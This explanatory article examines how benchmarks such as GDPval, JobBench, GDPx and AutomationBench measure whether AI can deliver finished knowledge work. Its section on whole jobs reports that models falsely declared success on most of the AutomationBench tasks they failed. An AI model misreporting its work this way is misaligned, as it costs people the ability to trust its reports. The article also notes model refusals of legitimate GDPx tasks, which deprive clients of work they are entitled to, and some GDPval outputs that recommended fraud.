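# Can AI complete whole knowledge-work tasks? The evidence, and how to measure delegated work

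## What delegating finished work means

Delegating finished work to AI means giving an AI system the instructions and files for a job and getting back a product, such as a report, spreadsheet, design or working program, that no person drafted or steered. It differs from the older habit of asking a chatbot for help while doing the job oneself. Companies now sell AI for this purpose. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 with the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, advertises financial analysis reports "that could take a week of effort".

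That phrase is too vague to be much use to a buyer. It doesn't specify whose week is meant, how often the report is right, or who finds the mistakes when it isn't. Researchers who test AI on finished work have to specify these things, and they have done so in different ways, which is a large part of why their results differ so much.

### Three ways to use AI on one memo

In financial due diligence, a buyer or lender examines a company's accounts before putting money in. For example, an analyst at an investment firm might have a week to read a company's accounts, contracts and forecasts and write a memo for the partners who will decide on the deal. There are three ways to use AI in this job.

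An AI model can offer suggestions to a human writer. For example, an analyst might ask it which liabilities a particular kind of company tends to understate, or have it check a formula or tighten a paragraph. She reviews every figure before including it, so a bad suggestion usually wastes only a minute of her time.

An AI model can write a draft that a human finishes. For example, the model reads the files and writes a whole memo. An analyst then checks the figures against the accounts, cuts a section, rewrites the conclusion and signs the memo. The model may have written most of the words, but the analyst decides when the memo is finished.

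An AI system can also return a deliverable, the finished product that a client or manager asked for, which people use as it is. In this arrangement, a partner sends the request and the files straight to the AI system, then passes the memo it returns to the other partners. The partner may read the memo first and may refuse it, but nobody corrects it.

Only this last arrangement is delegation of finished work. It differs from drafting in what people do with the file afterwards, because the AI system may do exactly the same thing in both cases. If the partner asks for a finished memo and then spends an evening correcting it, the delegation has turned into drafting. A statement that "AI wrote the report" therefore means little without some record of the edits.

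The effect of an AI system's error depends on how people use its work, as an example from *DeliverBench* shows. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt eleven professional projects, including a financial due diligence, from real materials with the help of experts in each field. Partway through the due diligence, the AI system, which ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2, received feedback correcting a payment due in 2026 from about 48.4 million yuan to about 42.5 million. It wrote the correct amount in the workbook's change note but left the old amount in the capital-expenditure schedule, where the calculation still used it. An analyst who built that schedule herself would probably have entered the new figure. An analyst finishing a draft might have caught the mistake if she had checked the schedule as well as the note. A partner who used the workbook as returned would have passed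 on a schedule that overstated the payment by about 14%.

The size of a delegated job is separate from how much finishing a human has to do. Liu and colleagues distinguish helping with part of a task, completing a single task, and delivering a whole project whose files have to agree with one another. For example, an AI's success at writing a two-page memo for a firm is weak evidence that it can deliver the entire package of memo, financial model and closing documents.

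### The parts of a test

Any test of delegation starts with a *brief*, the instructions and files the client hands over. For the memo, the brief would consist of the accounts, the question the partners want answered and the form the answer should take.

An *agent* then does the work. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps using tools such as files, a browser and ordinary software, whereas a chatbot answers once and stops. The model gets those tools from a *scaffold*, which some researchers call a harness. This is the software around the model, and it also supplies memory and a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The same scaffold can run different models. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.2 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and they report scores for "model–harness systems" rather than for models alone.

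A score reflects both the model and its scaffolding. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested three newer models on freelance projects with stronger scaffolding than before. Scores rose considerably, but because the models and scaffolding changed together, the totals don't show how much of the rise came from better models.

The *acceptance standard* is the rule that decides whether a deliverable counts as done, and changing it can affect a result more than switching to a new model does. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), of the MIT FutureTech research group, had AI models attempt more than 3,000 text-based work tasks and collected over 17,000 evaluations, on a scale from 1 to 9, from people who hold the relevant jobs. According to Fortune (2026), a 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or useful without edits, and models of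 late 2025 reached that mark on roughly 65% of tasks. When the bar was 9, or "superior", the probability of success never exceeded 50%. The same experiment therefore supports both "AI usually succeeds" and "AI fails at least half the time", depending on the standard. Because a 9 describes the quality of the work, and even work on a simple task can fall short of it, the lower figure does not by itself support Fortune's conclusion that AI struggles with complicated, many-step jobs.

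Other testers let whoever would use the work set the standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published one researcher's attempt to hand his own job over to AI. He counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result in practice. An outsider can hardly check that judgment, but it is very close to the one a manager makes about delegated work.

*Rework* is the human time spent correcting or redoing a deliverable after the agent returns it. The amount depends on the acceptance standard. A stricter partner sends more memos back for repair, but this catches errors that someone else would otherwise have to fix later, often at a worse time.

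### O\*NET and the list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. Their standard tool, as Epoch AI notes, is O\*NET (the Occupational Information Network), the US government's free database of occupations. The Department of Labor sponsors it through a grant to North Carolina's Department of Commerce. Several tests of AI at work draw on it.

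O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview* lists 1,016 occupational titles in the database, with detailed data for 923 of them. Each of the database's more than 19,000 task statements briefly describes something that people in an occupation do. These statements link to over 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 325 intermediate activities and 41 general ones, so researchers can choose how finely to divide work. Li and colleagues derived their 3,000 tasks from O\*NET and kept only text-based work, so their results cover the part of the economy that a language model can attempt. For its survey of how workers use AI, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Epoch AI took only ten activities from the database, including analysing data and maintaining records, and chose them by how many people do them.

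An O\*NET task statement names a kind of work but leaves out details that a brief would include, such as the accounts to read, the partner who needs an answer, and the standard for acceptable work. Anyone who builds a test from the statement has to supply these details, so two teams that start from the same statement can end up with tests of very different difficulty.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to choose fields of work by O\*NET or by their share of the economy, as it says OpenAI's test GDPval and another test, Agents' Last Exam, do. It argues that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks cannot justify the price of the best models. The paper's own test leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to track what the most expensive models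 are good for, but it would be a poor way to find out what AI can do in the jobs most people hold. For that, a broad list like O\*NET still seems the better place to start.

A job is more than a list of tasks, even a complete one. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of paid digital work, including GDPval, and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but in their view high scores would not imply that AI could take over an entire profession. With the due-diligence memo, for example, somebody has to notice that the firm needs one and work out what should go into the brief.

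### Four claims inside one question

"Can AI do the work?" bundles together at least four claims:

1. AI can produce acceptable work of this kind at least once.
2. It does so reliably.
3. People actually hand such work over.
4. Handing it over saves time or money after checking.

One good memo is enough to establish that an agent is capable of the task, as long as the tester can show that nobody steered the agent or secretly picked the best of twenty attempts. Establishing reliability takes many attempts and an honest count of the failures. If an agent gets the memo right 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good memo in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The chance that all five are good is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The second figure matters more to a firm that needs memos on five companies and would rather not read them all closely, even though one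 good memo is enough for a demonstration.

A success rate across many tasks is also ambiguous. If an agent tries a hundred different tasks once each and succeeds at forty, it may have mastered those forty kinds of work and be hopeless at the other sixty, or it may have a 40% chance of succeeding at any of them. A manager could delegate the forty kinds of work in the first case, but couldn't delegate anything without checking the results in the second. Repeated attempts at each task would distinguish the two cases, but they multiply the cost of a test.

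Tests of an agent cannot show whether people hand work over to it, because that depends on how people behave. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026, and one in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Yet across all the tasks for which respondents used AI, they used only 6% of its outputs unchanged, and 66% with minor edits or none. Judging by these figures, much of what people call handing work over is closer to having AI produce a draft that a person finishes, even if the edits are light.

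In the same survey, workers reported time savings on 53% of tasks where AI did most or all of the work, compared with 37% where it did only part. Roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, and that share was similar regardless of how much AI did. These figures reflect workers' own impressions, and Epoch AI points out that people may delegate more of a task when they are trying to save time or when the task suits AI. A survey can't rule out these explanations, but a controlled study can address them by comparing work with and without AI, ideally with random assignment.

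The four claims also can't be ordered so that each implies the one before it. A firm may hand over work that an agent does unreliably because errors in it do little harm. It may keep work that an agent does reliably with its own staff because the person who has to sign the memo will insist on reading every source. Checking may also take too long. If the analyst needs thirty hours to write the memo and twenty-eight to verify one that an agent wrote, even a very good agent saves her only two hours.

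Two results from November 2026 make different claims, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 did work up to professional standard on 41.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

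The 41.3% success rate and Epoch AI's result of "none" can both be true of the same model. The 41.3% is good evidence that the model can do a fair range of paid work, but it also means the model failed on well over half of the projects, and a client cannot know beforehand whether it will succeed on a new one. Epoch AI's test requires reliability and sets a high standard for it. In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, considered a task fit to automate only when the output met every item they would expect of a human employee. They had also dropped a basic chart-making task, because a model could already produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time and Epoch AI had begun to automate that step. Leaving out work that models can already do makes a result of "none" a little less surprising. Neither figure shows whether freelance clients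 or research groups save anything by delegating.

A tester has to establish capability and reliability first, and the sections below follow the order of that work. The tester chooses tasks that represent a job, then sets the acceptance standard, which may be an expert's deliverable, a paying client's judgment or an organisation's rule for its own staff. Long tasks and multi-stage projects need their own methods, and every test needs a way of grading, whether by people, rubrics or AI models. The tester then counts the cost of checking and redoing work, measures how much work people delegate in practice, and compares case reports with controlled studies of productivity.

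## Choosing tasks that represent a job

A test of delegation uses a few dozen or a few hundred tasks to represent a much larger body of work. Its score applies to that work only if the tasks resemble it in difficulty as well as subject. Suppose an investment firm's analysts mostly update figures in existing spreadsheets and occasionally write a due-diligence memo. A test made only of memos would probably make an agent look less useful to the firm than it is, while a test made only of spreadsheet updates wouldn't show whether the agent can write memos.

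Nobody has a full record of what a profession does, so test makers need another way to choose tasks. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) starts from the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the duties that workers say they would like to hand over. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses long projects supplied by experts who had already completed them. For its GDPx test, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, picked the fields where it expects the most advanced models to be worth the most. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) takes its tasks from workflows at Zapier, whose software connects business applications.

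| Test | Tasks | What earns the score | High score (model, date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 in 44 occupations | An expert rates the AI's work at least as good as a professional's | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, early 2026) |
| JobBench | 130 in 35 occupations; 65 in the main set | Weighted share of rubrics passed | 45.9% on the main set (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 in 55 fields; about 150 public | Full marks on a task, mostly from automatic checks | 24.0% on the public tasks (GPT-5.5, mid-2026) |
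| GDPx | 206 in 11 fields | Varies by field; all or nothing by default in law and finance | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| AutomationBench | 600 public, 657 private | Every check on the final state of the software passes | 43% to 68%, depending on the department (best model in each, late 2026) |

The percentages measure different things, so a reader can't rank the tests by difficulty from the last column alone.

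### What each rule lets in

Choosing tasks by GDP gives broad coverage, but with gaps. According to Epoch AI, GDPval took the nine largest sectors and, within each, the five highest-earning occupations whose work is mainly digital. Each occupation got about the same number of tasks, so the overall score weights occupations about equally, regardless of how many people work in each. Sun and colleagues, who built Agents' Last Exam, mapped earlier tests onto their own list of 55 fields and found that GDPval covered only 16. The comparison somewhat favors Agents' Last Exam, because they built it to cover the fields on that list.

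JobBench starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each O\*NET duty of their occupation. Li, Feng and colleagues kept occupations that averaged above 3 and ranked them by total wages, so economic weight still affects the selection. But the survey does change the tasks. GDPval's task for a reporter is to edit a story from a ready-made packet of sources. The reporters surveyed for JobBench most wanted to hand over checking sources, so one task on its website gives the agent conflicting records about lead in Connecticut's water. The agent must return a pitch memo, a workbook and a log of at least fifteen verified sources. One trap in the files is a stricter federal limit that regulators finalised in 2024 but cannot yet enforce.

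Each JobBench rubric is a chain of yes-or-no checks, and an agent earns the rubric's points only if every check passes. But the final score adds up points across rubrics, so an agent could in principle score 45.9% without fully completing any task.

Two features of JobBench's sample also limit what we can conclude from its scores. JobBench ran each candidate task with several agents and kept it only if the attempts, taken together, passed more than 90% of its rubrics. This is a sensible way to catch broken rubrics, but it also removes duties that no current agent can do, even if workers very much want to hand them off. The main set has fewer than two tasks per occupation. GPT-5.2 scored 88% on human-resources work and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 56%, a gap that probably reflects one or two tasks rather than a real decline.

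Agents' Last Exam covers long, difficult work. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. Sun and colleagues accepted a project only if it matched professional practice, took an expert substantial time and had a result that a script or a narrow set of questions could check. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because nothing about the result is objectively checkable. They would accept reproducing an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original. The test therefore leaves out much of the open-ended design work that clients pay for, and it's hard to see how a test with automatic grading could avoid this.

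The overall score also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest tier, 22.7% in a tier that covers every field, and none in the hardest. Without the hardest tier, its overall score would rise from 24.0% to roughly 31%. On an earlier version of the test, covered in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, the same combination scored 26.2% overall and 8.6% on the hardest tier. Sun and colleagues created the tiers to let research groups choose tasks that fit their budgets, and the proportion of tasks in each tier doesn't match the mix of work in anybody's working week.

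Kan and colleagues present the difficulty of GDPx as an advantage, because low scores leave room to tell future models apart. They made its tasks with 14 specialised data suppliers, and the best model on release day, Claude Opus 5.5, scored just 12%. This difficulty is useful for ranking models, but it means the scores don't estimate how often AI succeeds at ordinary legal or financial work. Some failures are also refusals, because safety filters stop certain models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those fields and think either one is defensible. The ranking with refusals seems more relevant to delegation, since a client who gets nothing back still has to find someone else to do the job.

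AutomationBench is weighted toward difficult workflows rather than everyday office work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* says it is built on patterns from over two billion tasks a month, but the paper describes a narrower source. The benchmark covers the six departments, such as sales and finance, where customers most often automate work. Within them, Shepard and Salimans looked for workflows that are difficult to set up, using ones submitted with negative feedback on Zapier's own agent product. AI models then wrote fictional tasks with the same structure, and the makers added misleading records and conflicting policies to tasks that proved too easy.

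In one example, a manager asks the agent to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database has three companies with almost the same name, the exchange-rate table has an outdated row, and the rule about who to notify is in an email the manager doesn't mention. The agent passes only if it updates the right record, emails the right people with the right figures, and emails nobody else.

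The best model at launch in April 2026 passed 9.9% of such tasks. Even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 97% of a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions. Most firms presumably have work of both kinds, and a firm can't tell from either figure what proportion of its own requests resemble the Meridian one. By late 2026, the best model in each department passed between 43% (human resources) and 68% (marketing and operations).

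The scoring rule also makes a large difference here. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a version with 657 private tasks from the same test. It scores the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking a rule, so partly finished tasks earn credit. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* reports a score of 79.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on that measure. Under Zapier's all-or-nothing rule, no model scores above 68% in any department.

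The choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, where Gemini 4 Neon comes sixth with 10.1%. On AutomationBench, Neon leads in four of the six departments and Astra only in human resources. A firm that used GDPx to choose a model for its marketing workflows could easily pick the wrong one.

### When the score covers only part of the product

Even well-chosen tasks can give a misleading score if the grader checks only part of what the job requires. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every test should report the kind of work it represents, the test conditions, the product that the next person needs, and the part of that product the score covers.

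To name kinds of work consistently, the researchers started with 18,796 O\*NET task statements and removed those that were outside their scope or came from occupations that need little preparation. They then clustered a subset by computer and reviewed the clusters by hand, which produced 18 activities that recur across occupations, including analysis, design, inspection, record-keeping and advising. Of the 12,464 statements they labelled, 1,732 describe analysis and only 30 describe enforcing rules. These counts don't show how many hours people spend on each activity.

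Hua and colleagues applied their scheme to GDPval and two other tests, and in all three the score covered only part of the required product. One of these tests, OfficeQA Pro, consists of questions about a collection of US Treasury bulletins. One question calls for an inflation-adjusted comparison of defence spending in 1940 and 1953, and the grader checks only the final number. A model that remembered the answer would get full marks without opening a bulletin, although the test is presented as measuring reasoning from those documents. Hua and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for cases like this, where a test doesn't check something that its own task or claim requires.

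They treat a requirement that comes only from the wider workplace differently. One GDPval task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving federal grants to different applicants. In a real agency, somebody would also have to approve and file the tool, but the task doesn't include those steps. The score can still be valid for the tool, but it doesn't extend to the grant-review process around it. This distinction seems right, because a test maker can fix an evaluation gap by adding a check but can only address the missing approval step by claiming less.

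There is little evidence on how common such gaps are. Hua and colleagues examined one task from GDPval, one from OfficeQA Pro, and a whole set of 25 from the software benchmark APEX-SWE, where 13 tasks let wrong data pass. But what graders check varies across the field. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) lists different tests that check a written answer, the state of a computer, or a finished file.

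### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

Sun and colleagues write that an agent that passes their exam would be ready for sustained, valuable work in that profession. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reached the opposite view about the three tests they reviewed: GDPval, the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. Their argument also applies to most of the tests above.

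GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents each give the agent one fixed set of instructions, and the agent works alone and returns one set of outputs. People at work usually go back and forth with whoever wants the result, to agree on what it should contain and get comments on early versions. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply exactly the information needed, so the agent doesn't have to work out what is relevant. APEX-Agents deliberately adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, though Brand and Burnham can't tell how realistic this is. None of the three tests places the task inside a company with its own policies and strategy. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if AI scores highly on these tests, professionals will spend less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking.

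However, some paid work does arrive as a self-contained commission. Clients on the freelance platform Upwork had paid an average of about $600 for each project in the Remote Labor Index, and Brand and Burnham acknowledge that clean briefs are more realistic for freelancing. When the Center for AI Safety reports that an agent's share of acceptable projects has risen, that is evidence about real commissions, even if the agent could not hold a job.

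I think this reply has limits, because every project in the index was checked for complete instructions and materials. The index therefore probably includes few commissions that depended on weeks of messages between client and freelancer. It also favours products that a grader can judge by looking or listening. However, self-contained work may become a larger part of the economy, because managers will have more reason to write complete briefs once agents can carry them out.

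For most salaried jobs, four things are still usually missing from these tests:

- Somebody has to find out what the client or manager wants. In AutomationBench the agent cannot ask a clarifying question, and in the other tests the brief normally arrives finished.
- Somebody has to gather the context. JobBench and AutomationBench cover part of this by scattering facts across files and inboxes, and Hong and colleagues included it when they tested AI on Epoch AI's own work. But a test rarely requires an agent to discover that another department has the figures and to get permission to use them.
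- Workers have to deal with colleagues who disagree, reply late or change their minds. Li, Feng and colleagues list real-time collaboration among the things JobBench leaves out.
- Somebody has to answer for the result. When Claude Opus 4.7 failed a task in AutomationBench, it had declared success 72% of the time, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the figure was 91%. The person who passed on such work would have to explain the error.

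### Drawing a fair sample from a team's own work

A firm that wants to know what AI can do for one of its teams has an advantage over the makers of public tests because it can sample the team's own work. The method below is *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the work into groups and drawing tasks at random from each.

1. List every deliverable the team handed over in a fixed past period, such as the last quarter, and the hours each one took. The dull ones and the ones that went badly belong on the list too. If the log is patchy, sent emails and shared folders will usually fill the gaps.
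2. Sort the list into a few groups by kind of work and size. The 18 activities of Hua and colleagues can serve as a first set of labels.
3. Draw the same number at random from each group, and don't replace an item because it looks too hard. If an item can't be turned into a brief, perhaps because it depended on a private phone call, keep it in the sample and count it as work the agent couldn't take over.
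4. Give the agent what the worker had on the day the job began, and no facts that came to light later. Web access needs care here. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed, so an agent can look up what was once a forecast.
5. Weight each group's result by its share of the team's work.

The last step often changes the answer more than anything else. Suppose the investment team from the earlier example finished 200 deliverables in a quarter, which took 1,240 hours, and tested an agent on ten from each of three groups:

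| Kind of work | Deliverables | Hours each | Total hours | Acceptable in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet updates | 140 | 2 | 280 | 9 of 10 |
| Company profiles | 45 | 8 | 360 | 5 of 10 |
| Due-diligence memos | 15 | 40 | 600 | 1 of 10 |

The agent succeeded on 15 of the 30 tasks, or 50%, but that figure describes only the sample. Weighted by number of deliverables, the success rate is (140 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.1) / 200, or 75%. Weighted by hours, it is (280 × 0.9 + 360 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.1) / 1,240, or about 40%. The agent could therefore handle an estimated 75% of the requests the manager's team receives, which take up about 40% of its production time. With only ten tasks in each group, the 40% estimate could easily be off by more than ten percentage points.

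The log also records only the hours spent on deliverables. If the team worked 2,000 hours that quarter, the other 760 went to tasks such as attending meetings, working out what the partners wanted, and answering questions about old memos. The agent's acceptable work then corresponds to 492 of the 2,000 hours, or about 25% of the team's time, not counting the time needed to check it.

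## Comparing AI deliverables with an expert's

In the investment team's sample above, some memos counted as acceptable, but the example didn't specify who decides. One way is to put the agent's memo next to an experienced analyst's and ask a second analyst which is better, without revealing who wrote which. OpenAI's GDPval uses this method. Its results are easy to misread because they measure how the work compares with an expert's, not whether it is good enough to use.

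### How GDPval works

GDPval's 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, from lawyers and software developers to concierges and police supervisors. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and based its 2025 scores on them.

People who had done the job wrote the tasks. They had at least four years' experience and 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Each writer turned a piece of professional work into a brief, usually with reference files, and supplied a finished deliverable. Other experts then reviewed each task an average of five times, partly to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material provided. The experts estimated that half of the public tasks would take a professional five hours or less, and that the longest would take 100 hours.

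The conference poster for *GDPval* shows one brief in full. The agent plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge team needs a written procedure for booking these stays. The agent receives one document with the steps and another with screenshots, and has to turn them into a branded PDF that staff can follow in print or on a screen. Since the agent is given the steps, the job is mostly to organise and present them.

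The agent works from the brief alone and can't ask questions. For the first results, OpenAI ran each model three times on every public task, and three experts from the occupation graded each deliverable, giving nine judgments per task, or 1,980 per model. The grader sees the brief, the reference files and two unlabelled deliverables, and rates the AI version as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

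The comparison is not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style. *GDPval* acknowledges that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts with strong feelings about AI could have used such clues to favor or penalize its work.

### The win-or-tie rate

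The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader rates the AI deliverable better than or equal to the expert's. Suppose an agent writes the same due-diligence memo three times, and three analysts compare each version with a senior colleague's:

| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Better | Tie | Worse |
| Second version | Tie | Worse | Worse |
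| Third version | Better | Better | Worse |

The agent has three wins, two ties and four losses. Its win-or-tie rate is (3 + 2) / 9, or 56%. The rate is 33% if only wins count and 44% if a tie counts as half a win. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard gives both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate, so readers should check which one a headline uses.

Counting ties makes sense for delegation, because a firm can gain from a memo that is as good as its analyst's. But it also raises the parity line above 50%. If two professionals are equally good and graders call a share *t* of their comparisons a tie, each wins (1 − *t*)/2 of the time and has a win-or-tie rate of (1 + *t*)/2. With two ties in nine comparisons, parity is 61%. The agent's 56%, from three wins, two ties and four losses, is therefore slightly below parity. The poster for *GDPval* treats 50% as the parity line, which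 is right only if there are no ties.

An agent can lose to an expert and still produce work that a client would accept, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that only half the deliverables are usable. OpenAI checked this by asking other experts to rate deliverables from GPT-5, its main model at the time, that had lost their comparisons. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers things like insulting a customer or recommending fraud. In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

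GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of the losing deliverables were unfit for use, then about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit, and nearly 2% were catastrophic. By this rough count, about four in five were usable, even though only about 39% won or tied.

The estimate assumes that every deliverable that won or tied was usable, which may be too generous. *GDPval* acknowledges that the human version may itself be undesirable. If both memos overlook the same unpaid tax bill, the agent's can win the comparison and still mislead the partners. The severity of the worst failures also matters. A firm might accept a slightly thin memo half the time but refuse to delegate if one memo in fifty could lead it into a disastrous deal.

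### Why experts rejected the work in 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 47.6%. The first version of the paper described this as "just over half the tasks", which a later version corrected to just under half. GPT-5 reached about 39%, roughly three times the rate of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in spring 2024. Far stronger models have replaced all of these, but the 2025 results are still useful because they show where the work fell short.

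In government, retail and wholesale trade, the best models came close to the professionals, while in some other sectors every model had low rates. Results also differed widely between occupations, but each occupation's result rests on only five briefs. Nine judgments per brief reduce the effect of an unusual grader, but an unusual set of briefs could still skew an occupation's result.

Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and every other type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. *GDPval* cautions that the occupations that produce plain text differ from those that produce other files, so the format may not be the cause. The models also ran in different software, so the scores compare products as much as models. OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and it ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' interfaces, to get the best performance from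 each. Win-or-tie rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Graders had to justify each choice in writing, and OpenAI used an AI model to sort their reasons. The table combines the detailed categories in *GDPval* into three groups and shows each group as a share of all the deliverables from each model.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
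|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing files, content or visuals, or the wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Unusable files or broken formatting | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The most common failure for all four models was not following the brief. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide files they had promised or to use the reference data. Graders recorded far fewer factual errors, but with an hour or two for each comparison, they may not have traced every figure to its source.

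The faults in the table add up to about 15% of Claude's deliverables and 18% of GPT-5's, but the two models lost about 52% and 61% of their comparisons. In many of the other losses, the model's deliverable probably had no outright fault, but the expert's was more complete or better judged. This is consistent with the experts' ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables, which were most often "acceptable but subpar".

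Some of the faults were easy to reduce. Black squares had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, apparently because of unusual characters. OpenAI wrote general instructions telling the model to avoid such characters, convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. But in the same experiment OpenAI improved the scaffold and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts, so a client who sent the brief once with better instructions might see a smaller gain.

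### Clear briefs and a single expert's version

Experts rated 89% of GDPval's task briefs as well specified, which fits Brand and Burnham's objection that the test gives the agent exactly the information it needs. OpenAI concedes this in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), using the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right thing to write.

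In one experiment, OpenAI cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and it struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its results can't be compared with the main scores.

The experiment confirms that an agent's score depends partly on the effort the client puts into the brief. It doesn't show how well an agent would do if it could ask questions. A junior analyst given a vague request would normally ask the partner to clarify, and an agent that asked two sensible questions might recover much of what the shorter brief left out. OpenAI has said it wants future versions to be more interactive. Until then, the scores apply best to managers who write clear briefs, and GPT-5's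 decline with the shorter brief is a reason for others to expect less.

A less obvious problem is that each brief has only one human deliverable to compare against. The same person normally wrote both, which gives the human version an advantage because its author knows exactly what the brief was meant to ask for. But if that professional did a mediocre job, the agent looks better than it is.

The graders don't fully agree either. *GDPval* reports that two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Two people choosing at random between "better" and "worse" would agree 50% of the time. Much of this disagreement averages out over 1,980 judgments, but the bias from comparing AI with expert work that is too weak or too strong does not.

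A firm running its own comparison can test the standard set by its analyst's memos by asking a second analyst to write some of the same memos and entering them in the blind comparison alongside the agent's. If the second analyst wins or ties against the first 60% of the time, an agent that does so 58% of the time is doing about as well as a colleague would. If the second analyst reaches 85%, the first analyst's memos probably set a low standard.

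### Scores since 2025

Win-or-tie rates rose quickly after the first results. Fortune (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the trade site Aigazine gave 74.1% for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's latest published rates appear to be those in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April 2026.

| Model | Published | Win-or-tie rate | Who ran it | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
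| GPT-5 | September 2025 | about 39% | OpenAI | Experts in each occupation |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | OpenAI, through Anthropic's interface | Experts in each occupation |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | OpenAI | Experts, according to Aigazine |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | Not stated | Not stated |
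| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% | OpenAI | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | OpenAI | Not stated |

GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means that graders preferred the professional's version in only about 15% of comparisons. Even though the score includes ties, this is a very strong result on self-contained tasks with clear briefs. The score doesn't measure how bad the model's work was in the other 15%, and the severity ratings for GPT-5 can't be applied to a model this much better. Small gaps between models deserve little weight, since GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder questions and higher accuracy, scored 82.3%, below the ordinary GPT-5.5.

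The 2025 paper states that experts did the grading. The April 2026 announcement gives only the scores and the settings OpenAI used for its own models, not who or what did the grading. This matters because OpenAI also has an automated grader, which agreed less well with human experts when it judged OpenAI's more capable models.

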